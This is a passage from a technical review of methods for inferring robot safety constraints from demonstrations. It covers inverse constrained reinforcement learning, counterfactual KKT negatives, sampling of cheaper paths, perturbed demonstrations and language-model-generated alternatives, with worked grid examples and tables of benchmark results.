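SafeQIL uses no synthetic violations, but its classifier still needs examples to compare with the demonstrations, so it uses the learner's own attempts. These mix safe and unsafe behaviour without labels, which makes the method close to positive-unlabelled learning. Because the learner has to make these attempts, SafeQIL needs a simulator, as many ICRL methods do.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks and repeated the training with three random seeds. They compared SafeQIL with SAC, a standard learning method without constraints, and VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost:

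| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Simple robot, circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car, press button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car, push box | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92% compared with SAC. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that it consistently reduces violations compared with methods that infer constraints. This is true of an older ICRL method they also tested, but VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. The difference on the box-pushing task is much smaller than the variation between runs. The better argument for SafeQIL is that its rewards on both car tasks were higher than VICRL's, although still negative. The human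 operators earned positive rewards on every task with no violations.

Learning without an explicit rule avoids the need to choose among constraints that explain the demonstrations equally well, but it leaves engineers with no rule to inspect. If TeLEx learns a clearance of 0.47 m and the intended limit is 0.5 m, an engineer can correct the number. SafeQIL combines caution with the task reward inside a neural network, so an engineer cannot read off a minimum distance or use it in a shield for another robot. The classifier can indicate that a state is unfamiliar, but not which safety rule, if any, the state would break.

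### Harmless novelty

The main objection to all these methods is that they treat unfamiliar behaviour as suspect. Suppose a program has 40 recordings and sets one limit, at the most extreme recorded value, on each of 12 independent signals. A new run by the same operator has a 1 in 41 chance of breaking any particular limit, and so about a 26% chance of breaking at least one. These limits would therefore reject about a quarter of that operator's new runs, even if all of them were safe.

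Tight limits also do not show which signals matter. Jha and colleagues simulated two agents patrolling a small area, each heading for whichever intruder was closest. TeLEx learned that the agents always stay at least 4.998 apart. This distance was a side effect of how the agents chose their targets, and no rule required it. An engineer who enforced it would forbid harmless meetings between the agents.

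Those who use no negatives can reply with another result from Lindner and colleagues. For any policy outside the convex hull, there is a possible set of constraints under which every expert behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe. The hull's boundary gives one such set. Anyone who allows behaviour outside the hull therefore needs an additional assumption. The result is a good reason to ask for that assumption, but not to reject it. For instance, an engineer may know that extra clearance is never dangerous, and could then safely allow wider passes than any in the recordings.

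The argument that excessive strictness only causes delay holds only if there is a safe fallback. Stopping is safe before a junction but can be deadly on a motorway. The learned minimum speed of about 74 km/h creates the opposite problem, since it would forbid braking when braking is the safe choice.

Pruning is the most direct answer to the complaint about irrelevant limits, but it uses evidence from outside the demonstrations. Baert and colleagues keep a rule when a reward-seeking policy repeatedly breaks it, so the training reward affects which rules remain. They may prune a limit because one task gives the policy no reason to cross it, but that limit may be essential in a task that does.

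## The case for treating better-rewarded alternatives as violations

The reward can help the learner find a rule as well as prune one it has already found. If an expert was collecting as much reward as the rules allowed, and a better-rewarded path was available, something on that path must have been forbidden. The learner can then count the path as a violation even though nobody took it.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is the quicker route. The expert takes the upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. The learner's simulator contains no lion, so a policy trained there for reward alone would cross the lower bridge, and the expert's detour is the only sign that it should not.

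A known reward also helps to separate forbidden behaviour from merely pointless behaviour, because it shows what the operator gave up by avoiding each.

### The proof and its premises

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this argument for short stretches of a recording, as the basis of a method they call Counterfactual KKT, or CF-KKT. Take any state on the expert's path, and consider some other sequence of H actions starting there. Its score is

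J = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r_{H−1} + γᴴ·V*(x_H),

where r₀ to r_{H−1} are the rewards along the way and x_H is the state in which the sequence ends. V*(x_H) is the value of continuing, meaning the most reward anyone could still collect from x_H without breaking the constraint. If there is no allowed way to continue, V* is minus infinity. The lemma states that if the alternative scores higher than the expert's own actions, it breaks the constraint in at least one of its H steps.

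The proof is by contradiction. The expert's whole path is optimal, so the part from the chosen state onward is also the best allowed path from that state. Suppose the alternative scores higher and obeys the constraint at every step. Its score cannot be minus infinity, so an allowed continuation exists. Joining the alternative to the best such continuation gives an allowed path that earns more than the expert's, which is impossible if the expert was optimal.

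The value of continuing stops the learner from treating dead ends as violations. Suppose the expert collects a reward of 6 in the next few steps and 10 afterwards. A robot that drives into an alcove beside the goal collects 8 in the same few steps, because it gets closer to the goal. It then collects only 5, because it has to back out. Without discounting, the alcove totals 13 and the expert's path totals 16. A learner that compared only the 8 with the 6 would wrongly conclude that the alcove was forbidden.

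The lemma has four premises, and each can fail in its own way.

The learner must know the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so ICRL methods generally assume that the reward is observable. If the reward includes only time but the operator was also saving battery power, the learner will mistake power-saving driving for obedience to a rule.

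The expert must be optimal, since any shortcut the expert simply overlooked would also look forbidden.

The learner needs a correct model of how actions change the state. If the model lets a robot turn more sharply than it really can, the learner will find shortcuts that the operator could not have taken and infer that a rule forbids them.

The value of continuing, V*, must also be correct, but it depends on the constraint that the learner has to infer. In the lion example, the steps leading up to the lower bridge are harmless. If the learner calculates the value at the end of that approach as though the robot could cross the bridge, the approach scores higher than the expert's route, and the learner wrongly labels those steps as violations.

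Zhang and colleagues describe these premises as sufficient conditions that they do not expect to hold exactly in practice.

### Finding the forbidden cell

Even when all the premises hold, a better-rewarded path shows only that something on it is forbidden. The following grid example shows how a learner can narrow down what is forbidden. A robot moves up, down, left or right, and each move has a reward of −1.

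| S | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | E | F | H |

In one recording, the operator drives from S to G through D, E, F and H, which takes five moves. The path through B and C takes only three, so at least one of those cells must be forbidden. No other path from S to G takes fewer than five moves.

In another recording, the operator drives from F to G through C. This path is as short as possible, so there is no better-rewarded alternative to learn from. But it shows that C is allowed, so B must be the forbidden cell.

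Without the reward, the same two recordings would show that every cell except B is acceptable, but not whether B is forbidden or just unvisited.

### Sampling cheaper paths

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They work with costs instead of rewards, so a better-rewarded alternative is a path with a lower cost. They assume the learner is given the cost, the dynamics, the limits on the controls, and the start and goal of each task. Every path that satisfies these known requirements and has a lower cost than an optimal demonstration must break the unknown constraint.

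There are usually far too many better-rewarded paths to list, so the algorithm samples them with a technique called hit-and-run. It treats each path as a point in a space with many dimensions. For example, a path of 20 positions on a flat floor is a point with 40 coordinates, ignoring the controls. Starting from one better-rewarded path, the algorithm moves a random distance in a random direction, staying within the set of better-rewarded paths, and then repeats this from the new path. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set.

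The algorithm then divides the space of possible situations into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. An integer program, which is a search over whole-number values, looks for an assignment that meets two conditions:

- the values along every demonstration add up to 0
- the values along every cheaper path add up to at least 1.

In the small grid, these conditions include O(B) + O(C) ≥ 1 from the shortcut and O(C) = 0 from the recording through C, so O(B) = 1. To test whether a cell must be forbidden, the algorithm assumes the cell is allowed and searches again for an assignment that meets all the conditions. If there is none, the cell must be forbidden.

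A better-rewarded path that crosses many unfamiliar cells reveals little about which ones are forbidden. If it crosses ten, it shows only that at least one is forbidden, which rules out one of the 1,024 possible combinations of allowed and forbidden cells. Chou and colleagues therefore also change only a short piece of a demonstration. If the changed path is better rewarded and contains only one unfamiliar cell, that cell is forbidden.

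They measured the benefit on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, ways to mark 25 cells as allowed or forbidden. The table shows how many remained possible after each demonstration:

| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrations and cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

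The last three possibilities differ only in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. No further demonstration could distinguish between them, because no task on this grid has a better-rewarded path through just one of the two cells.

### What the samples can prove

Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit. If a robot moves at most Δx in each time step, the learner can be certain only about forbidden states within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. Any path from outside has to pass through this outer shell to reach the interior, so a rule that forbids only the shell fits all the evidence, and the interior might be allowed. For a robot that moves up to 10 cm per step, the learner can prove at most that the outer 10 cm of a flowerbed are forbidden.

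A complete shell would keep that robot out, since it cannot jump across. A faster robot with 30 cm steps could step over the shell and land on the flowers. The shell may also have gaps. If the aim is to minimise path length, a demonstration that runs straight along the edge of the flowerbed has no shorter alternative, so we can't infer anything from it about what lies beside it. In the experiments, the cells that the algorithm could prove forbidden covered much less than the true forbidden region.

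Under suitable conditions on the grid and the size of the region, the proven cells all lie inside the true forbidden region. Chou and colleagues call this result conservative, meaning that it never forbids anything harmless. As a safety rule, however, it is incautious, because a robot that avoided only the proven cells could drive into other forbidden ones. Learners that use no negatives tend instead to forbid too much.

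To fill the gaps, they add a preference for smooth regions, in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same status. With this preference, the integer program recovered a U-shaped region without error. But the guarantee no longer applies, since the added cells depend on the preference as well as the evidence.

### Choosing the most likely rule

Smoothness is one way to choose among the rules that fit, but there is no particular reason to expect every safety rule to be smooth. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask which constraint makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume an expert who usually chooses well-rewarded paths but sometimes settles for less. The probability of an allowed path ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

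P(ξ) = e^{R(ξ)} / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^{R} over all allowed paths. A constraint removes paths from this sum. That makes Z smaller and every remaining path more probable. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration.

In the small grid, eight paths lead from S to G without visiting a cell twice. One takes three moves, six take five and one takes seven. With a reward of −1 per move, the operator's five-move detour has the following probability:

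| Forbidden cells | Paths left | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 7% |
| B | 2 | 50% |
| C | 2 | 50% |
| B and C | 1 | 100% |

Forbidding either B or C makes the detour much more likely, mainly because it removes the three-move shortcut. Forbidding both makes it certain, so likelihood alone favours the strictest rule, as it did with the clearance limits. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, starting with the one that raises the likelihood most, and Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the objective for the number of forbidden items. The recording through C rules out every constraint that includes C, so of the two, only B can be forbidden. Forbidding B raises the joint probability of the two recordings from about 3% to 25%.

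This method also allows for an expert who doesn't always earn the highest reward, because it gives some probability to paths that earn less. But the expert must still obey the constraints, because if a single recording passes through a forbidden cell, the learner can no longer forbid that cell.

Scobee and Sastry also suggest where a known reward might come from. They learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from recordings made after the obstacle was added. This works if someone recorded people there beforehand and nothing but the obstacle has changed since.

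### Alternatives from a trained policy

Summing over all paths is possible on a small grid but not for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden cells with a neural network, ζ(s,a), whose output is close to 1 for allowed actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. They replace the sum over paths with a sample from a policy. Their algorithm, which gave ICRL its name, repeats two steps:

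1. Train a policy to collect as much reward as possible while avoiding whatever ζ currently forbids.
2. Compare the policy's trajectories with the demonstrations, and adjust ζ.

The adjustment follows the slope of the likelihood, which is

(average of ∇log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ over the policy's trajectories).

Moving along this slope raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the policy goes. At first the policy takes the bridge with the lion, so ζ falls there. Once the policy uses the same bridge as the expert, the two averages cancel and the adjustments stop. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids only what is needed to explain the demonstrations.

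Training a new policy for every adjustment would be slow, so the algorithm reuses old trajectories for several adjustments and reweights each step by the ratio of the new ζ to the old ζ. It trains a new policy once the old policy differs too much from the one the new ζ would produce.

The loop no longer needs a formula for the dynamics, because a simulator supplies the trajectories. But it also drops the test on which the optimality argument depends, because it counts every trajectory of the policy as a negative, even if that trajectory earns no more than the expert's. A half-trained policy that wanders around a car park may earn much less than the expert, and then the argument gives no reason to think it broke a rule. Where the policy and the expert visit the same states, the two averages pull ζ in opposite directions, and Liu and colleagues warn that this can slow training and make the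 learner forbid safe states.

The loop is also hard to train. In the general formulation, the learner adjusts the policy, the rule and the penalty for breaking the rule, and each depends on the others. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this three-level problem as inherently complex.

### Alternatives from an archive

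*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents ICSDICE, which avoids the ICRL loop's risky exploration by learning from a fixed dataset. ICSDICE estimates "superior distributions", patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's. It treats the difference between these patterns and the expert's behaviour as evidence of a constraint. Like the ICRL loop, it favours sparse constraints, which forbid little.

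This again relies on comparison with the expert's reward, but it needs a source of better-rewarded behaviour. On the standard tests, ICSDICE receives 50,000 expert transitions (single steps from one state to the next) and another 200,000 from policies that may have broken the constraint. If no one in the archive went near the lower bridge, the archive contains little evidence about what crossing it would have earned.

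### Alternatives from a learned model

CF-KKT is designed for the case in which the archive holds nothing but acceptable behaviour. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues generate its alternatives as follows:

1. Train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, using expert transitions only.
2. Train another network, V̂, to predict how much reward the expert went on to collect from each state. It stands in for the unknown V*.
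3. Pick 256 stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations. For each one, make 64 altered copies by adding random noise to the expert's controls at every step.
4. Run each altered copy through the learned dynamics, starting from the same state as the expert. Run the expert's own controls through the same model for comparison.
5. Score each run by its discounted reward over the 24 steps plus the discounted V̂ of its final state. Keep the copies that score higher than the expert's controls.

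The difference in score is called the advantage, so step 5 is a positive-advantage filter. Each copy that passes it becomes a synthetic negative. The learner has a third network, ĉ, which represents the constraint and should be positive for forbidden states. For each negative, it tries to reduce the margin loss

max(m − average of ĉ along the path, 0)²,

where the margin m is 2 in the maze tests and 1 in the robot tests. With a margin of 1, a path with an average ĉ of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36, and a path with an average of 1 or more has none.

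The lemma guarantees only that each path contains at least one forbidden step, but this loss raises ĉ along the whole path. If a robot crosses a forbidden strip in one step and spends the other 23 on open ground, the loss pushes the learner to forbid the open ground as well. Zhang and colleagues defend averaging over the path because it gives a smoother signal and because, when they checked, most of the states on the selected paths broke the true constraint.

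The quality of the negatives also depends on how far the altered copies stray from the demonstrations. The robot tests use noise with a standard deviation of 2, although the controls only range from −1 to 1. If the expert's control is close to zero, about 62% of the altered controls end up at −1 or 1. A robot that jerks between these extremes for 24 steps may soon reach states that no demonstration covers, where both the dynamics model and V̂ have to extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues list the model's accuracy away from the demonstrations among the method's limitations.

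### What the optimality terms add

A rule that forbade everything would have no margin loss, so the learner also needs evidence from the demonstrations. CF-KKT gets this evidence using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test that the best solution to a constrained problem normally has to pass.

Suppose a robot saves time by passing closer to a pedestrian, so that the cost is simply the clearance d, and an unknown rule requires d ≥ θ. In the usual notation, the constraint is c = θ − d ≤ 0. The KKT conditions use a multiplier λ, which measures how hard the rule holds the robot back:

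- the slope of d + λ·(θ − d) with respect to d is zero, so 1 − λ = 0
- λ is not negative
- λ·(θ − d) = 0, so λ can be positive only if the robot is exactly at the limit.

The slope gives λ = 1. Since λ is positive, the robot must be at the limit, so θ = d. A single optimal pass at 0.5 m therefore shows that the limit is exactly 0.5 m. Learners without a reward could not identify the limit from any number of passes.

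The same calculation shows how strongly the method relies on the expert acting optimally. If the operator also passed people at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m, these passes cannot all be optimal under a fixed limit and a constant wish to get closer. The direct route may have run 1.0 m from the pedestrian, so the operator gained nothing by moving closer. In that case λ is zero and the pass gives only an upper bound on the limit. Alternatively, the operator may have been careless with time. The learner needs the task behind each pass as an input to distinguish these cases.

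When the form of the rule is known and only a number is missing, Zhang and colleagues solve for that number without synthetic negatives. They used one expert trajectory for each of four simulated machines. For a quadcopter avoiding a sphere, the method recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly, and for a swimming robot it found 0.048 instead of 0.04. The two walking robots had to keep their position above −3. The method found a limit of −2.98 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but −2.05 for the four-legged BlockedAnt, which wrongly forbids almost one unit of safe positions. Zhang and colleagues link this larger error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well. ICSDICE, given the same form of rule and additional data, found −1.23 and −3.99.

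They also prove that, under smoothness conditions, a small error in the learned dynamics changes the recovered number by at most a roughly proportional amount. The proof covers only small errors and only this version of the method.

When the form of the rule is unknown, CF-KKT trains ĉ with four penalties on the demonstrations. They apply when the slope condition fails, when ĉ forbids a demonstrated state, when λ·ĉ differs from zero, and when ĉ is far from zero in either direction. The last penalty keeps the demonstrations close to the boundary of the learned rule, much like the tightness score in TeLEx. The full training objective adds these penalties to the margin loss.

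These terms only approximate the KKT conditions. The exact conditions link each step of a trajectory to the next, but training with these links produced infinite or undefined losses on two tasks and ruined the reward on the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each step separately and calculate λ from ĉ by a fixed formula. At the boundary, where ĉ is zero, λ is always 50, regardless of how much the expert would gain by crossing it. The lemma's guarantee does not extend to a rule trained this way, so the case for the rule must rest on experiments.

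### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues first tested how well CF-KKT recovers the shape of a forbidden region in four simulated mazes, where a robot steers by accelerating towards a goal. A planner that knew the forbidden region produced about 30,000 acceptable transitions for each maze. ICSDICE received these and another 7,000 that might include violations.

CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425 on the overlap score that Baert and colleagues used for their forbidden region, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was widest in a maze with a disc-shaped obstacle (0.815 against 0.428) and narrowest in a maze called Wide (0.724 against 0.600).

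To put the methods on the same scale, the test labelled each method's top 15% of positions by ĉ as forbidden. The overlap therefore shows that CF-KKT is better at ranking positions from safe to unsafe, but not that it would put the boundary in the right place on its own.

They then planned routes around each learned forbidden region and measured the share of time the robot spent in the true one. With CF-KKT instead of ICSDICE, this share fell from 17.4% to 4.2% in the maze called Obstacle, from 20.0% to 8.5% in Wide, from 14.0% to 8.0% in Disk and from 20.9% to 9.3% in Zigzag. The rule does not account for all the remaining violations. Even when the planner had the true map, the robot spent 6.0% of the time in Zigzag's forbidden region because the controller cut corners. With CF-KKT, the robot still reached the goal from an average of 17.7 of 20 starts in Wide and 18.7 in Zigzag, compared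 with 18.3 and 17.3 for ICSDICE, so the gain in safety did not come from standing still.

The harder tests used five walking and hopping robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The states have between 11 and 27 dimensions, and each task has a hidden constraint. The table gives the average number of violating steps in an episode of 1,000 steps, over ten random seeds:

| Robot | Hidden constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT with a learned reward |
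|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| BlockedAnt | joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| BlockedHopper | foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah | position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker | forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, CF-KKT had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. The smallest reduction, on HalfCheetah, is well within the variation between runs, since the standard deviation was 49 for CF-KKT and 59 for ICSDICE. CF-KKT also earned more reward on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper.

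CF-KKT learned its constraint from expert transitions alone, but the policies that produced the table's figures also trained on the 200,000 transitions from possibly unsafe policies, after a filter had removed any transitions that the learned rule forbids. Zhang and colleagues kept this procedure to make the comparison with ICSDICE fair. Someone with no unsafe recordings would have to train the final policy another way.

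The last column shows how much the method depends on knowing the reward. When a neural network estimated the reward, violations rose on every task, to almost six times as many on BlockedAnt. CF-KKT then did worse than ICSDICE on BlockedAnt and HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues reduced violations by also training the reward network to match the slope of the true reward, which brought them down from 133.5 to 51.1 on HalfCheetah. They conclude that the method can remain effective with a learned reward if its slope is accurate. But the correction used the true reward's slope, which someone who had to learn the reward would not have.

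### Rules that cost the expert nothing

These tasks also suit the optimality argument unusually well. The Ant and Walker robots earn reward for moving forwards, and their hidden constraint is a speed limit. Going faster is almost the only easy way to earn more, so the better-rewarded alternatives quickly reach the forbidden states. The link is weaker in HalfCheetah, where the robot earns reward for speed in either direction but the constraint forbids positions below −3, so an altered run can take many steps to break it.

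Treating better-rewarded alternatives as violations cannot reveal a rule if breaking that rule never increases reward. Suppose a delivery robot must not reverse near pedestrians, and reversing is also slower than driving forwards. No better-rewarded alternative involves reversing, so the learner never produces a negative example that would forbid it.

ICRL methods leave this gap by design when they look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour. Liu and colleagues regard constraints that do not affect the expert's path as less significant. They are right for the recorded task, since a robot with the same reward has no reason to reverse either. The rule against reversing matters when someone gives the robot a different job, such as sweeping a square, where backing up covers ground it would otherwise miss. Demonstrations of several tasks can reveal more of the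 rules, because each task gives the operator a reason to break different ones.

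## The case for altering demonstrations by procedure or with a language model

When obeying a rule doesn't lower the operator's reward, as with a ban on reversing near pedestrians, a learner can't find a better-rewarded alternative to the demonstrated behaviour. A designer can still create evidence for the rule by taking a recording in which the robot drives forwards past a person, changing it so that the robot reverses, and labelling the result a violation.

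People can usually tell which changes make behaviour less safe, even when they cannot state the safety rule, and this approach relies on that knowledge. Few people could say how close a robot may come to a stranger, but nearly everyone would agree that 0.3 m is worse than 0.5 m, and that driving through a red light is worse than stopping. A designer writing a reward would also have to decide how many seconds of delay are worth ten extra centimetres of clearance. Altering a recording doesn't require that decision. The operator doesn't have to be optimal either, so a timid driver who overlooks every shortcut is good enough, as long as the driving is acceptable and the alteration makes it worse.

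### Outliers scattered around the data

Artificial negatives can also be generated without any knowledge of direction. In *One-Class Learning with Multi-Objective Genetic Programming*, Curry and Heywood (2007) wanted to evolve small programs that recognise one class of record in three medical datasets, and had between 105 and 181 real examples of that class to learn from. To stand in for the missing class, they spread random points evenly through a ball with one dimension per feature, then moved and rescaled the ball to fit around the real examples.

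They generated 10,000 outliers for each of the datasets with six and nine features. On the third dataset, which has 13 features, 10,000 outliers often led to programs that classified everything as an outlier, so they used 100,000. That is still sparse in 13 dimensions, where a regular grid of 100,000 points would have only about 2.4 points along each axis.

Curry and Heywood compared their programs with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, trained with and without the outliers. The table gives the percentage of real test records, from both classes, that each method classified correctly. The last row follows from the make-up of the test sets.

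| Method | Breast | Liver | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved programs, best of 50 runs | 90.8 | 72.1 | 77.3 |
| Evolved programs, median run | 70.1 | 66.3 | 57.3 |
| Support vector machine without outliers, best setting | 96.0 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Support vector machine with outliers, best setting | 85.1 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Calling everything an outlier | 65.5 | 58.1 | 54.7 |

The paper describes its programs as competitive, which is fair for the best runs, but the median run was only about 3 to 8 percentage points better than labelling everything an outlier. The support vector machine trained with outliers did worse than the one trained without them on two of the three datasets, perhaps because the outliers outnumbered the real examples by at least 55 to 1.

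Random outliers can also lead to safety rules that forbid harmless behaviour. The ball surrounds the data on every side, so it contains passes at 3 m as well as passes at 0.1 m. A learner that has to reject all of them will forbid the robot from keeping a large distance from people. Anyone who knows that extra clearance is harmless could leave out the distant passes.

### States that an unconstrained agent would visit

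Baert and colleagues, at Ghent University, instead look for negatives in places where an agent that ignored the rule would want to go. Their *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* tests this on the toy navigation task described earlier, in which agents travel from the bottom left of a map to the top right in as few steps as possible. The method generates its negatives in four steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the states in the demonstrations. This is a neural network that compresses each state and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar states well, so a large error suggests that the experts rarely went there.
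2. In a simulator without the constraint, train a policy to collect as much reward as possible.
3. Record that policy's trajectories.
4. Pass the states from these trajectories and from the demonstrations through the autoencoder. Label states with a large error as possibly forbidden and states with a small error as allowed.

A second neural network then learns the rule from the labelled states. Its first layer learns up to ten straight boundaries, such as "x is less than 10.9". The next layer joins boundaries with "and", in up to 25 groups, and the last joins the groups with "or". In this task the network learned to forbid every position where

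x < 10.9 and y > 7.6,

which gave the overlap of 0.86 with the true forbidden region.

Like other methods that need a known reward, this one can't discover a rule against behaviour that wouldn't increase the reward. But it labels individual states, whereas CF-KKT penalises a whole path. For example, the expert and the unconstrained agent both pass through the start and the goal. Those states appear in the demonstrations, so the autoencoder classifies them as allowed even on a path that later breaks the rule.

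The readable formula also shows how bad demonstrations distort the learned rule. When 20% of the trajectories came from agents that ignored the constraint, the lower edge of the forbidden region dropped from y = 7.6 to 4.4, which made the rule too strict. At 30%, the edge rose to 13.8, which left much of the forbidden region open. An engineer who knew only the overlap scores of 0.67 and 0.40 could not tell that the first rule would cause detours and the second would cause violations.

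### Ten ways to make a recording worse

*EvoPlan* makes its negatives without a reward, using ten procedures that Nukapotula and colleagues call modes. Each mode pushes one or two of a demonstration's signals out of the observed range. Their examples include speeding, reckless turning, crowding the space in front of the robot, tailgating and running a red light. A tailgating mode would shorten the gap to the vehicle ahead.

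Nukapotula and colleagues intend a mode to specify only the direction of harm, so the search has to find any thresholds and "if" conditions in the data. The four recorded passes show how this can work. Suppose a mode moves every pass towards the pedestrian by the same distance. The learner looks for a minimum clearance that accepts all four demonstrations and rejects as many of the altered passes as possible:

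| Shift towards the pedestrian | Altered clearances (m) | Best limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | above 0.4 m, up to 0.5 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | above 0.3 m, up to 0.5 m |
| 0.4 m | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | above 0.4 m, up to 0.5 m |

The highest possible limit is 0.5 m in every row because it comes from the closest demonstration. The designer's choice of shift affects only how far below 0.5 m the limit could fall, and a preference for tight rules would determine where in that range it falls. *EvoPlan*'s real thresholds were similarly stable, changing by a median of 0.6% when Nukapotula and colleagues varied the size of the perturbations 16-fold.

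Another advantage of an altered recording over a random outlier is that it keeps everything about the original except the change. If all the demonstrations come from one wide pavement, so do all the negatives, so the learner can't separate the two sets by pavement width and has to use the signal altered by the mode.

It is less obvious how realistic the alteration should be. Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a person standing 3 m ahead, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. If a program doubles only the speed in the record, the time to collision is still recorded as 2 seconds, although it should now be 1. No robot could produce that recording, but it is useful for learning a speed limit because nothing else in it is unusual. If the program also corrects the time to collision, the recording becomes possible, but the learner can reject it with a limit on either speed or time to collision,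 so it may never learn a speed limit.

The modes also seem to contain more than a direction. One of them, density_mismatch, led to the pavement rule's exception for crowds. The exception catches altered recordings from this mode that the general limit of 0.48 m misses. The mode had therefore already linked crowd size to clearance, which is a strong hint about the structure of the rule. The search used the data to change the generator's crowd size from six to three, but the idea that crowds matter came from the designers.

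Nukapotula and colleagues also changed their terminology. In July 2026 they described an "LLM (large language model) violation generator", but their November version calls the altered recordings perturbed demonstrations. The newer term doesn't imply that every altered recording is a violation, since some may still be acceptable. They still regard the driving negatives as unambiguous violations, because running a red light is a violation at any speed. They contrast these with the pavement negatives, which test how tightly the rule fits the operators' usual behaviour.

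### What a language model can add

Having a language model add one more alteration to each recording, as *EvoPlan* does, may help because some bad behaviour does not consist of a single signal getting worse. A robot can be rude by driving between two people who are talking, cutting through a queue, or stopping on the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs, all at a normal speed and distance from everyone. A designer could write a procedure for each of these, but only after thinking of it. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about how people behave in public, so it may suggest cases the designer missed.

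A violation suggested by a language model is useful only if the learner's signals distinguish it from acceptable behaviour. Suppose the model proposes that the robot drive through a queue at a bus stop, with a minimum clearance of 0.8 m and a speed of 1 m/s. An operator may have passed scattered pedestrians at the same clearance and speed. If clearance and speed are the learner's only signals, the violation and the demonstration are identical, and every rule must accept both or reject both. To learn "don't cut through queues", the learner needs a signal for whether people are standing in a line.

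A language model also proposed the list of signals for *EvoPlan*. This could help if the model includes queues in both the list and the violations. If it omits them from both, nothing in the fitted rule will reveal the omission.

### Turning a description into a trajectory

"The robot cuts through the queue" is a sentence, while a learner needs positions and speeds. The most detailed example of how to convert one into the other comes from work on getting robots to follow instructions. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, wanted more varied training data for robots that navigate by camera. They used existing recordings to create endings that never happened:

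1. Split each recording into short segments, mainly at the points where the robot turns, and label every segment with one of six simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. Train a small policy to carry out these commands, given the camera image.
3. At the start of a segment, show a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) the scene and what the robot did next. Ask for a different instruction that the robot could have followed, together with the matching simple command. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the model might propose "go to the door" and "turn left".
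4. Let the small policy turn that command into eight steps of movement, and attach them to the recording as an alternative ending.

Generating suitable movements directly is difficult, so Glossop and colleagues use the vision-language model only to choose what the robot might do, and a policy trained on real robot data to work out how to do it. They produced 86,000 alternative endings for navigation with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the vision-language model.

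To generate violations, one could ask the model for a rude or dangerous instruction instead of a useful one. The small policy might still not produce a violation, because it learned to avoid collisions from recordings of competent navigation. Given "turn left" when a pedestrian is on the left, it may steer around the person. The learner would then receive a harmless trajectory labelled as a violation.

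*CAST* also creates no new camera images, so its endings do not show how other people would respond. A program could measure clearance by replaying the pedestrians' recorded movements, but real pedestrians often step aside when a robot turns towards them. In those cases, the replay would make the pass look closer than it would have been.

Eleven people checked a sample of 220 alternative endings and their instructions. They judged about 70% to be correct, meaning the objects, the movement and the relation between them all fitted the scene. The most common fault was an ending that would probably have caused a collision. Robots trained with the extra data nevertheless did 27% better than robots trained without it on 27 navigation instructions, and still avoided collisions well.

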